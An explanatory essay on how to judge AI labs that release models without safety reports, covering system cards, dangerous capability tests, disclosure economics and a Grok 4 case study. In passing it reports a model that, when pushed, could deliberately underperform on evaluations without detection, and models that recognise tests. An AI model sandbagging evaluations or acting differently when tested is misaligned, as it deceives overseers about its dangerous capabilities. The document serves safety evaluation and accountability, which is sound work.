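# Missing Safety Documentation and Missing Safety Testing: How to Judge AI Labs That Publish Little

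## What does a system card record, and how can testing and documentation come apart?

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a new model, usually on the day the model comes out. It describes the developer's safety tests, their results and the developer's conclusions. Some companies call much the same document a "model card". For researchers, policymakers and customers outside the company, the card is often the main source on how dangerous a new model might be. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes such cards as standard in the industry. It reports that xAI released Grok 4 without one, although an adviser to the company said xAI had run dangerous capability tests.

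Disputes of that kind mix up whether the developer ran safety tests, whether the tests were any good, and whether the developer disclosed them. Anyone can see whether a card exists, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out whether tests took place and how good they were. This makes it tempting to treat a missing card as proof that the developer ran no tests.

Recent system cards can be long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. (The two are the same model, but Fable, which is open to everyone, has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which Anthropic gives only to vetted users.) The card begins with catastrophic risks, which Anthropic assesses under its safety framework, a published policy on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Later chapters cover cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's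 conduct as an agent, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), its welfare and its general abilities. Some of the results companies report are unflattering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports that the model, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

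### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a high score is a bad result. A virology test in the Mythos 5.1 card shows how such an evaluation works.

Anthropic starts with a threat, in this case that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the company picks tasks that stand in for parts of it. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Human experts scored 0.221 on average, and Anthropic counts a model's result as notable if it matches or beats that figure.

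Then the testers choose which version of the model to test. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), and some lack the finished product's safety training. A model with safeguards may refuse questions about viruses, and refusals hide how well it could have answered. Suppose a model capable of scoring 0.58 refused two of every three questions, and the testers marked each refusal as a wrong answer. Its score would drop to about 0.19, below the human experts. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its biology scores from a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. Removing refusals is one form of elicitation, the general name for methods that bring out the most a model can do in a test. Other forms include giving the model tools or extra computing time.

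Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the experts' average. Anthropic considered this score alongside other evidence. On two longer tasks that cover acquiring a pathogen from start to finish, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just over the company's mark of 0.80. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis firms' screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that this test shows much about whether the designs would work in a laboratory. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model rated its help a median of 2 out of 4. Anthropic concluded that the model might cross the threshold, treated it as if it did, and applied the matching protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time and tighter security against theft of the model.

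### From the test to the published card

Anthropic starts testing a model well before releasing it with a system card. It evaluates several checkpoints during training, then decides on a risk level from the release candidate's results and the trend that led up to them. It also engages external evaluators to test the model, and considers their findings when deciding both the risk level and whether to launch. Much of what this process produces, such as raw answers, logs and advice to decision-makers, never leaves the company.

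Every well-run release includes a period, sometimes a long one, when the developer has tested the model but outsiders have no report. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use and test their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release; Anthropic used its Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI disclosed some of its findings on GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model, in *Path to Astra*, which discussed the company's assessment of Astra's cyber capabilities and promised details of the testing in the system card at launch.

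A system card can also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a change log. Nineteen days after the card first appeared, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

### Where the norm of publishing came from

Model cards were originally much shorter than they are now. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each model they release. It would have nine sections, running from basic details and intended use to test data, results and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned about unequal performance, because commercial face recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women and the documentation, where any existed, gave buyers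 little warning. A card would therefore break down results by age, race, sex and similar groups. The paper's two worked examples, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, posed far smaller risks than biological weapons do. Mitchell and colleagues also made clear that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces. They promised red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model in search of dangerous behaviour. They also promised a public report on every significant new model within scope, covering the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. But they had to include tests of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are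 responsible to publicly disclose". The promise applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a model weaker than the leader's without owing a report. Eight more companies joined that September under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, say that only the sixth of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. On their reading, a company could keep its other promises and leave no public evidence of it. This is true except for the red-teaming commitment, which also includes a promise to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same public reports.

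In May 2024 sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed a further set of commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they undertook to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment, publish a safety framework, explain what part outsiders play in the assessment, and provide "public transparency" about how they do this. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Even then, they should share more detail with trusted actors such as their home government. The signatories also affirmed the practice of publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations, but no clause requires a system card with each release or sets a date for one. The wording leaves open which information should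 be public and which should go only to governments, a question Belfield (2025) addresses in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. Some jurisdictions have since added legal duties to these voluntary commitments.

### Four cases, and the states between them

Testing and documentation can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. The examples are invented.

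| | Public report | No public report |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests run** | A lab runs a virology test before launch and publishes the score with the model. | A lab runs the same test, files the score internally and launches without a card. |
| **Tests not run** | A lab publishes a card that repeats last year's biology scores, having tested nothing on the new model. | A lab launches as soon as training ends, with no safety tests and no card. |

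Someone who looks only for a card cannot tell the two labs in the right-hand column apart. They can also make the opposite error and credit the lab at the lower left, which published a card, with testing that never happened.

Real releases are seldom so clear-cut. A lab may release a model on Monday and finish its biology tests on Friday, and readers of the system card can't tell unless it gives dates. A late card is weak evidence of late testing, though. Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had both released models before their cards, but they may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up.

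The tested checkpoint may also differ from the released one. In its summary of the catastrophic-risk findings for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it tested the final snapshot. But the detailed biology pages describe tests on several snapshots, and the experts who probed the model for weapons knowledge generally used an earlier one. Anthropic calls that earlier version representative, and it probably was, but readers have to take this on trust. The assumption would be much weaker for a lab that kept training its model for months after testing.

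Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because the tests did take place and the scores are real. METR, an independent evaluation group, compared twelve developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly call for evaluations to draw out a model's full capabilities. That has become more difficult because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. This adversarial experiment isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted, but it does mean that a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

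Testing also varies in what it covers. A lab might test a model thoroughly for cyberattacks but never for biological risks, so calling the model either "tested" or "untested" would be only partly true. Even Anthropic reserves the right to skip its most laborious studies, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not advance the frontier. That seems reasonable as long as the lab correctly judges where the frontier is.

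A developer may also report only to a government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request so that its capabilities could be assessed. The public release followed on 9 July 2026. Such an arrangement can let officials learn what a model can do before anyone else. If the developer then published nothing, the model would count as undocumented by the definition used here, even though someone outside the company had seen the evidence.

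### Why the difference matters

If nobody tests a model, even its developer doesn't know how dangerous it is and won't take the precautions that a bad result would have triggered. OpenAI strengthened its security controls around Astra after determining that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which its framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company. A lab that had not tested for this capability would have had no reason to strengthen its controls.

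If a developer runs safety tests but doesn't publish the results, it still knows them and may have acted on them, but outsiders can't check them. A published card gives outsiders specific claims to dispute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's card for its November models section by section and complained in one heading that "we are being gaslit" over the company's treatment of an autonomy threat. Anthropic may have a good answer, but Mowshowitz could not have raised this objection without the published card.

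These cases need different remedies. If a developer has not tested a model, it needs to run tests and delay release or restrict access until it has the results. A requirement only to publish would not ensure this, since a lab could comply with a card that says very little. If the developer tested the model but did not document it, the developer needs to publish the missing information or, where the details would help an attacker, show them to a government or to an auditor with access to the company's records. More testing would not help the public in this case. If the tests were poor, someone needs to run better ones, because a longer card about the same tests would not help.

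## What does a missing report say about whether tests were run?

A missing system card can be evidence that a developer skipped its safety tests, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how often labs that do test publish nothing. It is strong if those labs nearly always publish and weak if they often keep their results private.

### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, makes this exact. T means that a lab ran dangerous capability evaluations before release, S means that it published no card, and the vertical bar means "given".

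P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

The formula has three inputs, and the values here are invented. The first is the chance an observer gives, before looking for a card, that the lab tested, set here at 0.8. The second is the chance that a lab that did not test publishes no card, set at 0.95. The other 0.05 covers labs that publish a card padded with an older model's results. The third is the chance that a lab that tested publishes no card.

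Suppose that of 100 labs, 80 tested and 20 did not, and that 19 of those 20 publish nothing. If 10% of the labs that tested also publish nothing, then 8 of the 27 labs without a report tested, and the observer's estimate that such a lab tested falls from 0.8 to about 0.30. If 70% of the labs that tested publish nothing, then 56 of the 75 labs without a report tested, and the estimate falls only to about 0.75. A missing report makes it more likely than not that a lab skipped its tests only if fewer than about 24% of the labs that tested publish nothing.

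The starting estimate matters too, as these results from the same formula show.

| Chance of testing, before looking for a card | After silence, if tested labs are silent 10% of the time | If 30% | If 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Two people can therefore agree that a card is missing, agree on how secretive labs are, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether tests were run, because they started with different views of the company.

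The silence rate also changes over time. On launch day, many labs that tested may still be writing up their results, but six months later that explanation is less plausible. If the rate falls from 70% to 10% over those six months, the estimated probability that a lab with no card ran tests falls from 0.75 to 0.30, even with no other new evidence.

A missing card is also more informative when the lab has published one with every earlier model. If a lab never publishes cards, another missing one reveals very little about the latest model, because the lab would have been silent either way. Counting each silence as fresh evidence would therefore be a mistake. Suppose a lab tests either all its models or none, and releases three without cards. An observer using the 70% rate who treated the three silences as independent would lower the probability of testing from 0.8 to about 0.62. But if one company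 policy explains all three, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability falls only to 0.75. Awkwardly, a consistently secretive lab gives outsiders less reason to infer missing testing than a lab that lapses once, even though the secretive lab's documentation is missing every time.

The calculation treats testing as a single yes-or-no question, but an observer could do it separately for biological and cyber tests, with different inputs for each. The calculation does not cover how good the tests were.

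### Absent records in American courts

US federal courts can accept a gap in a business's records as evidence that something did not happen. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof of what they assert. Rule 803(7) is an exception. Its current text, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, allows a party to use the absence of a matter from a business's records to prove that the matter did not occur, if the business regularly kept records of matters of that kind. The opposing party can defeat the exception by showing that the possible source of the information, or some other circumstance, makes the evidence untrustworthy.

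*§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records*, part of a treatise on evidence, uses the example of a stolen rental car. To convict the thief, the prosecution has to show that no legitimate customer had rented the car at the time. It can do this with testimony that a search of the company's computer found no rental. Because a rental company records every rental, a real one would almost certainly have a record.

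The advisory committee that drafted the rule gave much the same reason in its notes, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*. If a record omits "a matter which would ordinarily be mentioned", the committee considered this "satisfactory evidence of its nonexistence". The requirement that the matter would "ordinarily" be mentioned corresponds to a low silence rate in Bayes' rule. A lab that had published a card with every major model for three years would come close to meeting this requirement, but one that publishes only occasionally would not.

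The rule is also hard to apply to system cards because it covers records that someone with knowledge makes at or near the time of an event, as a regular part of the work. A lab's evaluation logs fit that description well. If an investigator with access to those logs found no virology run for a new model, this would resemble the rental car case. A system card is a later, edited account for the public, so it may leave out tests that are in the logs.

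The committee's notes also discuss *Palmer v. Hoffman*, a 1943 Supreme Court case about a collision at a railway crossing. The Court upheld the exclusion of the train engineer's accident report because, in the committee's summary, it was prepared "for use in litigating, not railroading". Although that case concerned what a report contained, the same worry applies to what a report omits. Companies write system cards partly for critics, customers and regulators, so they have more reason to leave things out of them than out of their own logs.

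Rule 803(10) treats public records in a similar way and requires a "diligent search" before anyone can rely on their absence. The same requirement makes sense for AI observers, since a lab may have put its test results in a blog post or a technical report under another name. The drafters' notes on the rule distinguish two uses of an absent record. Sometimes the absence is itself the fact at issue, as in *People v. Love*, a 1923 Illinois case in which the court admitted an official certificate to show that someone had failed to file documents required by securities law. At other times a party offers the absence as proof that some other event never happened. A diligent search is enough to establish that a lab's documentation is missing, as with the unfiled securities documents. To infer that the lab never ran the tests, an observer also needs evidence that it would ordinarily have published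 the results.

The rule settles only whether a judge may admit such evidence. The jury still has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Why a lab might choose silence

Companies decide what to publish, but so far we have treated the silence rate as a fixed number, as if labs forgot to publish at random. Economists have studied how companies' decisions about what to disclose affect what others can infer from their silence.

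In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that voluntary disclosure should be complete. To apply their argument to AI labs, suppose that every lab has tested its model, that each result is a number from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe), and that results are spread evenly across that range. Labs can withhold a result but can't falsify one, and each wants outsiders to think its model is as safe as possible.

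If every lab stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5. Then every lab with a result above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those labs have published, the labs still silent have results between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders lower their estimate to 0.25. Now every lab above 0.25 gains by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 0.125, and so on. In the end, only a lab with the worst possible result has no reason to publish.

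This argument assumes everyone knows the lab ran tests, so silence suggests a very bad result but gives no information about whether the lab tested. A critic who says "they published nothing, so the results must be terrible" is relying on something like this reasoning, which conflicts with the claim that the lab never ran any tests.

The argument fails if outsiders don't know whether the lab has a result to hide. Ronald Dye raised this objection in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where he tried to explain why company managers withhold information such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not affect the firm's future earnings. If investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and be mistaken for a manager with none.

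Dye's reasoning gives a definite answer for AI labs once the numbers are filled in. Suppose 70% of labs have tested, their results are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and outsiders expect an untested model to score 0.5, the average. A lab that tested will publish if its result is better than c, the result outsiders would assume for a silent lab. Labs that tested and scored below c stay silent, so outsiders can't tell them from labs that didn't test.

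For outsiders to be right on average, c must equal the true average among silent labs. Out of all labs, 0.3 did not test, and their models average 0.5. Another 0.7 × c tested and hid the result, and theirs average c/2. Therefore:

c = (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7c × c/2) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7c)

This rearranges to 0.35c² + 0.3c − 0.15 = 0, and the positive solution is about 0.354. Labs that tested hide any result below about 0.35. The labs hiding results make up 0.7 × 0.354, or about 0.25, of all labs. Another 0.30 never tested, so about 45% of silent labs have tested.

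Bayes' rule also gives that 45%, starting from a 0.7 probability that a lab tested, with a silence rate of 35% for tested labs and 100% for untested ones. Dye's model also explains where the 35% comes from. In it, the silent labs that tested have an average result of only about 0.18, much worse than the 0.5 expected of untested labs, so learning that a silent lab had tested should make outsiders more worried about its AI model. Dye's model ignores the possibility that a real lab might have used the bad result to strengthen its safeguards.

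The answer also assumes that whether a lab has tested is a matter of chance, unrelated to how safe its model is, and that an untested lab can't prove it has no results. It further assumes that publishing is free, that nobody can fake a score, and that outsiders know all the percentages and reason correctly from them. The cases below change one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Labs hide results below | Share of silent labs that tested |
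|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 45% |
| 90% of labs have tested | 0.24 | 68% |
| Outsiders expect an untested model to score 0.3 | 0.24 | 35% |
| Publishing costs a lab 0.1 on the same scale | 0.46 | 52% |
| Half of outsiders treat silence as neutral and assume 0.5 | 0.43 | 50% |

The second row shows that as testing becomes more common, a lab that stays silent is more likely to have tested. This happens even though labs can hide less, because outsiders become more suspicious of silence. If every lab tested, the example would reduce to Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

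Publishing could give away a trade secret, help an attacker or simply take up staff time. When it has such drawbacks, even labs with middling results keep quiet, so silence is a little less damning. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) considered managers who hold some information that would hurt the firm if released and some that would not. He proposed a reason why they release only part of what they know, although many theories predicted they would release everything.

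If a company can be sued for concealing bad results, its silence can be good news. The company has a reason to reveal bad results promptly, so investors can take silence as a sign that it has none, and companies with good results have less need to announce them. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find this pattern in a model of company disclosure, where litigation risk "crowds out positive disclosures". They still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get more information to investors. Silence from an AI lab with a legal duty to report dangerous findings could therefore mean something different from silence from a lab with no such duty, but it would be reassuring only if the lab had looked for dangers and expected to be caught hiding them.

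### When a duty to publish discourages testing

Labs also decide whether to test, and rules about publication can change that decision. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) showed that a duty to disclose test results can remove a seller's reason to test how good its product is.

The same 0-to-1 scale can illustrate why. Suppose no lab has tested yet, outsiders rate every lab at 0.5, and running a test lowers a lab's payoff by 0.05. If publication is voluntary, a lab that tests can publish a result above 0.5 and withhold one below it. Half the time it gets a good result, averaging 0.75, and half the time it keeps its 0.5 rating. This averages 0.625, a gain of 0.125, which is more than the 0.05 it loses by testing, so it tests. As more labs test, outsiders think worse of labs that publish nothing, and the motive to test grows. In the end every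 lab tests, and almost all of them publish.

Now suppose a perfectly enforced rule requires any lab that tests to publish the result. A lab can no longer bury bad results, so testing leaves it at 0.5 on average, minus the 0.05 it paid for the test. Without a test it stays at 0.5, because outsiders know that a silent lab isn't hiding any results. As a result, no lab chooses to test. A missing report would then prove that a lab ran no tests, but the rule would have caused the lack of testing.

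Requiring labs to test as well as publish avoids the problem. Real labs also have reasons to test that the example leaves out. They need to know which safeguards a model requires, and some fear the consequences of releasing a dangerous one. A duty to publish is therefore unlikely to end testing. The more realistic danger is that a lab drops an optional test that might produce an embarrassing result.

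Labs can also choose which test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) analyses a seller who initially knows nothing about its product's quality and can pay for a test of its choice. The paper concludes that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. An AI lab's bare statement that its model is below a danger threshold resembles a pass/fail certificate. Readers learn that the model was tested and passed, but not by how much.

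### Do readers distrust silence enough?

All these models depend on how outsiders interpret silence, and people may be less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender holds private information and decides whether to reveal it. A receiver then acts on what the sender revealed, or on the sender's silence.

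Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But they withheld more than would have benefited them if receivers had been fully sceptical. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

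A column about these experiments, published on VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". In the example with 70% of labs tested, if half of readers treat silence as neutral, labs can hide results up to 0.43 instead of 0.35.

Players who learn the hidden answer after each round can become more suspicious over time. This finding about feedback is worrying for AI because people who read about releases seldom find out what an unpublished test showed, so they have little chance to learn the same way. But receivers in the game were judging how bad the hidden information was, not whether any existed. Someone can be too trusting about the results a lab has withheld and also too quick to assume it has none, and the experiments provide evidence only about the first mistake.

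### What clinical trials did and what their papers reported

Medicine has data on how often people do careful work and fail to report it. Researchers can usually compare a clinical trial's protocol, the detailed plan written before the trial starts, with the paper published later.

*Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols and published papers of trials run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded cancer trial network in the United States and Canada. The study covered every late-stage randomised trial that the group had finished or stopped since its founding in 1968. Three of the 59 trials had never led to a published paper, which left 56 protocols and 58 papers. The researchers extracted the methods from both and had the group's own statistical centre check the data.

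They looked at several safeguards against error. Allocation concealment means that whoever enrols a patient can't foresee which treatment the patient will get. An intention-to-treat analysis counts patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they didn't complete the treatment. A sample size calculation estimates beforehand how many patients a trial needs to keep the chances of finding an effect that isn't there, and of missing one that is, acceptably low.

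The trials were much better than their papers suggested. For example, all of them concealed allocation properly, but only 24 of the 58 papers mentioned it. The last column below shows how much can be inferred about a trial when its paper doesn't mention a safeguard, assuming that trials had every safeguard their papers reported.

| Safeguard | Trials that had it | Papers that reported it | Silent papers whose trial had it |
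|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 100% | 41% | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Clearly defined end points | 76% | 10% | 38 of 52 (73%) |
| Sample size calculation | 76% | 16% | 35 of 49 (71%) |
| Error rates set in advance | 74% | 10% | 37 of 52 (71%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 83% | 69% | 8 of 18 (44%) |

A reader who knew that 76% of these trials had a sample size calculation, and then found none in a paper, should have lowered the estimated chance that the trial had one only to 71%, because most papers left it out whether or not the researchers had done it. If a paper didn't mention intention-to-treat analysis, the estimate for that should have fallen much further, from 83% to 44%, because papers usually mentioned the analysis when a trial had used it. Soares and colleagues also found that papers reported patients who had dropped out as often as the original files did, 91% of the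 time, so when a paper didn't report them, the files probably didn't either. This pattern matches the condition in Rule 803(7). Even within a single organisation, a missing report can be nearly worthless as evidence on one subject and quite strong on another.

These trials were unusually good. The group could start a trial only after its protocol had passed peer review, the group's own committees and the US National Cancer Institute. Soares and colleagues accept that their sample may not represent trials in general. Two of the seven researchers also worked for the group's statistical unit, though it is hard to see who else could have checked the files. In the letter *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, Handoll (2004) welcomed the paper's reminder that reporting and methods differ, but objected that methods are not good in every discipline. An "established, motivated, and informed group"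 such as this one was likely to run its trials well.

Other evidence is mixed. Soares and colleagues cite an earlier study of 63 breast cancer trials that reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the papers with information from the lead investigators and found that faulty reporting reflected faulty methods. Soares and colleagues also cite a study that supports their own conclusion that well-run trials may be badly reported, but its evidence was indirect, based on three indicators of quality rather than on protocols.

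A later comparison in Denmark was less reassuring. Pildal and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2005) examined 102 trials whose protocols had gone to local ethics committees. In 96 of them, the published report left it unclear whether the trial had concealed allocation. The protocols showed adequate concealment for only 15 of the 96 and inadequate concealment for one. The other 80 protocols were unclear as well. An auditor who asks an AI lab for its test plans could likewise find that they don't settle the question.

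Good reporting on one part of a trial isn't a reliable guide to the reporting on other parts. *Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer* found that trials that described their radiotherapy adequately were less likely to show bias in how they reported side effects, but it found no such link for the main results on whether the treatment worked. The sample was small, and the study compared one kind of reporting with another, so it can't show how well the trials were run.

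Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, allows for this uncertainty in its methods. Its original tool let reviewers rate the risk of bias from each feature of a trial as "low", "high" or "unclear", using "unclear" when the report gave too little detail. A 2019 revision replaced "unclear" with "some concerns" as the middle verdict, but reviewers can still answer "no information" to the individual questions that lead to the verdict, and they are encouraged to contact the researchers. Under either version, missing detail does not automatically count as proof of bad methods.

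### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

The medical studies show that careful people can do a lot of work without reporting it. The percentages in those studies don't apply to AI labs, for several reasons.

The trials in Soares's comparison all had published papers, and only particular items were missing from them. The closest AI equivalent is a system card that covers cyberattacks but omits biology. A lab that publishes no card at all might be more like the three trials that never led to a paper, which the study left out.

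Motives also differ. A cancer researcher who concealed allocation properly had nothing to gain by hiding the fact. Soares and colleagues thought that researchers in the group were less aware of the need to report such details, and many of the trials predated CONSORT, a 1996 checklist of what a trial report should contain. An AI lab's omissions could also be innocent, but the lab may be withholding an alarming result, in which case Dye's model is a better guide than the trial data. AI labs also can't easily claim to be unaware of the norm, since many of them have made public commitments on reporting since 2023.

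Outsiders checked the cancer group's plans before any patient enrolled, which gave readers good reason to think the work was sound even when a paper gave few details. An AI company's closest equivalent to a protocol is its safety framework, but the company writes it itself, and it usually describes general plans for the company's models without specifying every test for a particular one. An observer who has the framework but no card knows what the lab promised, and has to estimate from its past conduct how often it keeps such promises and how often it doesn't report on them.

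## What happened when leading models were released without a safety report?

Between January 2025 and July 2026, six prominent models came out without a system card and drew criticism for it. Some safety results appeared for all six between six days and eight months after release. It is fairly easy to tell from these results whether a developer ever tested its model, but much harder to tell whether it did so before release.

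### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). Within three days the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had pointed out that it came without a model card. xAI's safety framework was also unfinished. The company had published a draft in February and promised an update within three months, but by July it had not produced one.

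Some critics made stronger claims than others. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, Al-Sibai quotes Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI. Barak complained that there was no system card and no information about dangerous capability evaluations, and said it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a company could do it without safety testing, or the reverse. Grok was giving advice on chemical weapons, drugs and methods of suicide, which gave Barak reason to doubt that the training had worked but little evidence of what xAI had tested.

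Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" because xAI had not documented its safety testing. In one post, which Nolan quotes, Marks wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. In another, he wrote that Google and OpenAI at least did something to assess safety before deployment and document the findings, and that "xAI does not". Strictly, this means only that xAI did not both assess safety and document the findings, but many readers would have taken it to mean that xAI had done no testing.

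Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, wrote that xAI "didn't do any dangerous capability evals", though the sentence opened with an abbreviation for "if I understand correctly". The post gave no inside evidence. Its case rested on xAI's poor draft framework and on how little xAI had published, which makes it a clear example of inferring missing testing from missing documentation.

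Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI and a director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that the claim was "false". He said xAI had run dangerous capability evaluations but gave no results. He was in a good position to know, but he also had some reason to defend the company. Nolan reported the denial on 17 July, so if it was accurate, xAI had run the tests before launch or within about a week of it. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would be published.

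xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after launch. It covers much of what the critics had asked about. xAI removed the model's safeguards to measure its dangerous capabilities, as good elicitation requires, and found strong ones.

| Test in the Grok 4 card | What it measures | Grok 4, developer version | Grok 4, web version | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
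| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | Solving problems in virology experiments | 60% | 71% | 22% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 47% | 44% | 38% |
| WMDP, biology | Knowledge useful for biological weapons | 87% | 88% | not given |
| WMDP, chemistry | Knowledge useful for chemical weapons | 83% | 85% | not given |
| CyBench | Solving 40 hacking challenges without hints | 43% | not given | not given |

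xAI named biology as the area of highest concern. It did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities, on the grounds that governments restrict the relevant information and control the materials. For cyberattacks, it also relied on "third-party testing" to conclude that the model remained below the level of a human professional. Stein-Perlman reported that the card had at first named the UK AI Security Institute as the tester, and that xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change or altering the card's date.

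The card therefore shows that xAI had tested Grok 4 by 20 August, but not that it had done so by 9 July, because the card gives no dates for the tests. It describes the versions "now available to our customers", which fits tests on the August product at least as well as tests before launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month later, is clearer and states that the company evaluated that model "prior to release". xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) likens Grok 4.1's pre-deployment testing to the tests in the Grok 4 card, but it compares what the tests covered and doesn't establish when xAI ran the earlier ones.

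The kind of test also doesn't show when xAI ran them. Most of the capability tests are ready-made sets of questions with known answers, and Hendrycks had helped to write some of them, including the virology test. xAI could have run them just as easily before launch as after the criticism began.

There is clearer evidence that the safeguards came after release. According to the card, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's test set, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. xAI credited much of this to a refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. But in late August, after xAI had published the card, Stein-Perlman found that the model still complied with a direct request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin. It stopped complying shortly afterwards.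 xAI later published the prompt's instructions against misuse, which it had apparently added in late August.

So the near-zero figures probably don't describe the model that people were using in July. Stein-Perlman raised another possible explanation. xAI built its test set from requests that showed clear criminal intent, and a model could refuse all of those while still answering a plainly worded chemistry question. In that case, xAI's test was real but too narrow to catch such questions.

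Hendrycks's denial also helps xAI less than it may seem to. xAI wrote that it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons requests because the model had strong capabilities in those fields. If xAI knew about those capabilities before launch, then either the filters were already running and failed to block the chemical weapons advice that Barak described, or xAI launched the model before they were ready. Either way, xAI would have known about the danger at launch, whereas a company that had not yet tested its model would not.

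Grok 4 most likely began in the "tests run, no public report" cell and moved to "tests run, public report" in August. The evidence that xAI ran tests before launch is largely Hendrycks's word. A former employee's lawsuit, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), adds weak evidence. It alleges that the employee asked in July 2025 for "stronger bio-risk evaluations", which suggests that xAI already had some.

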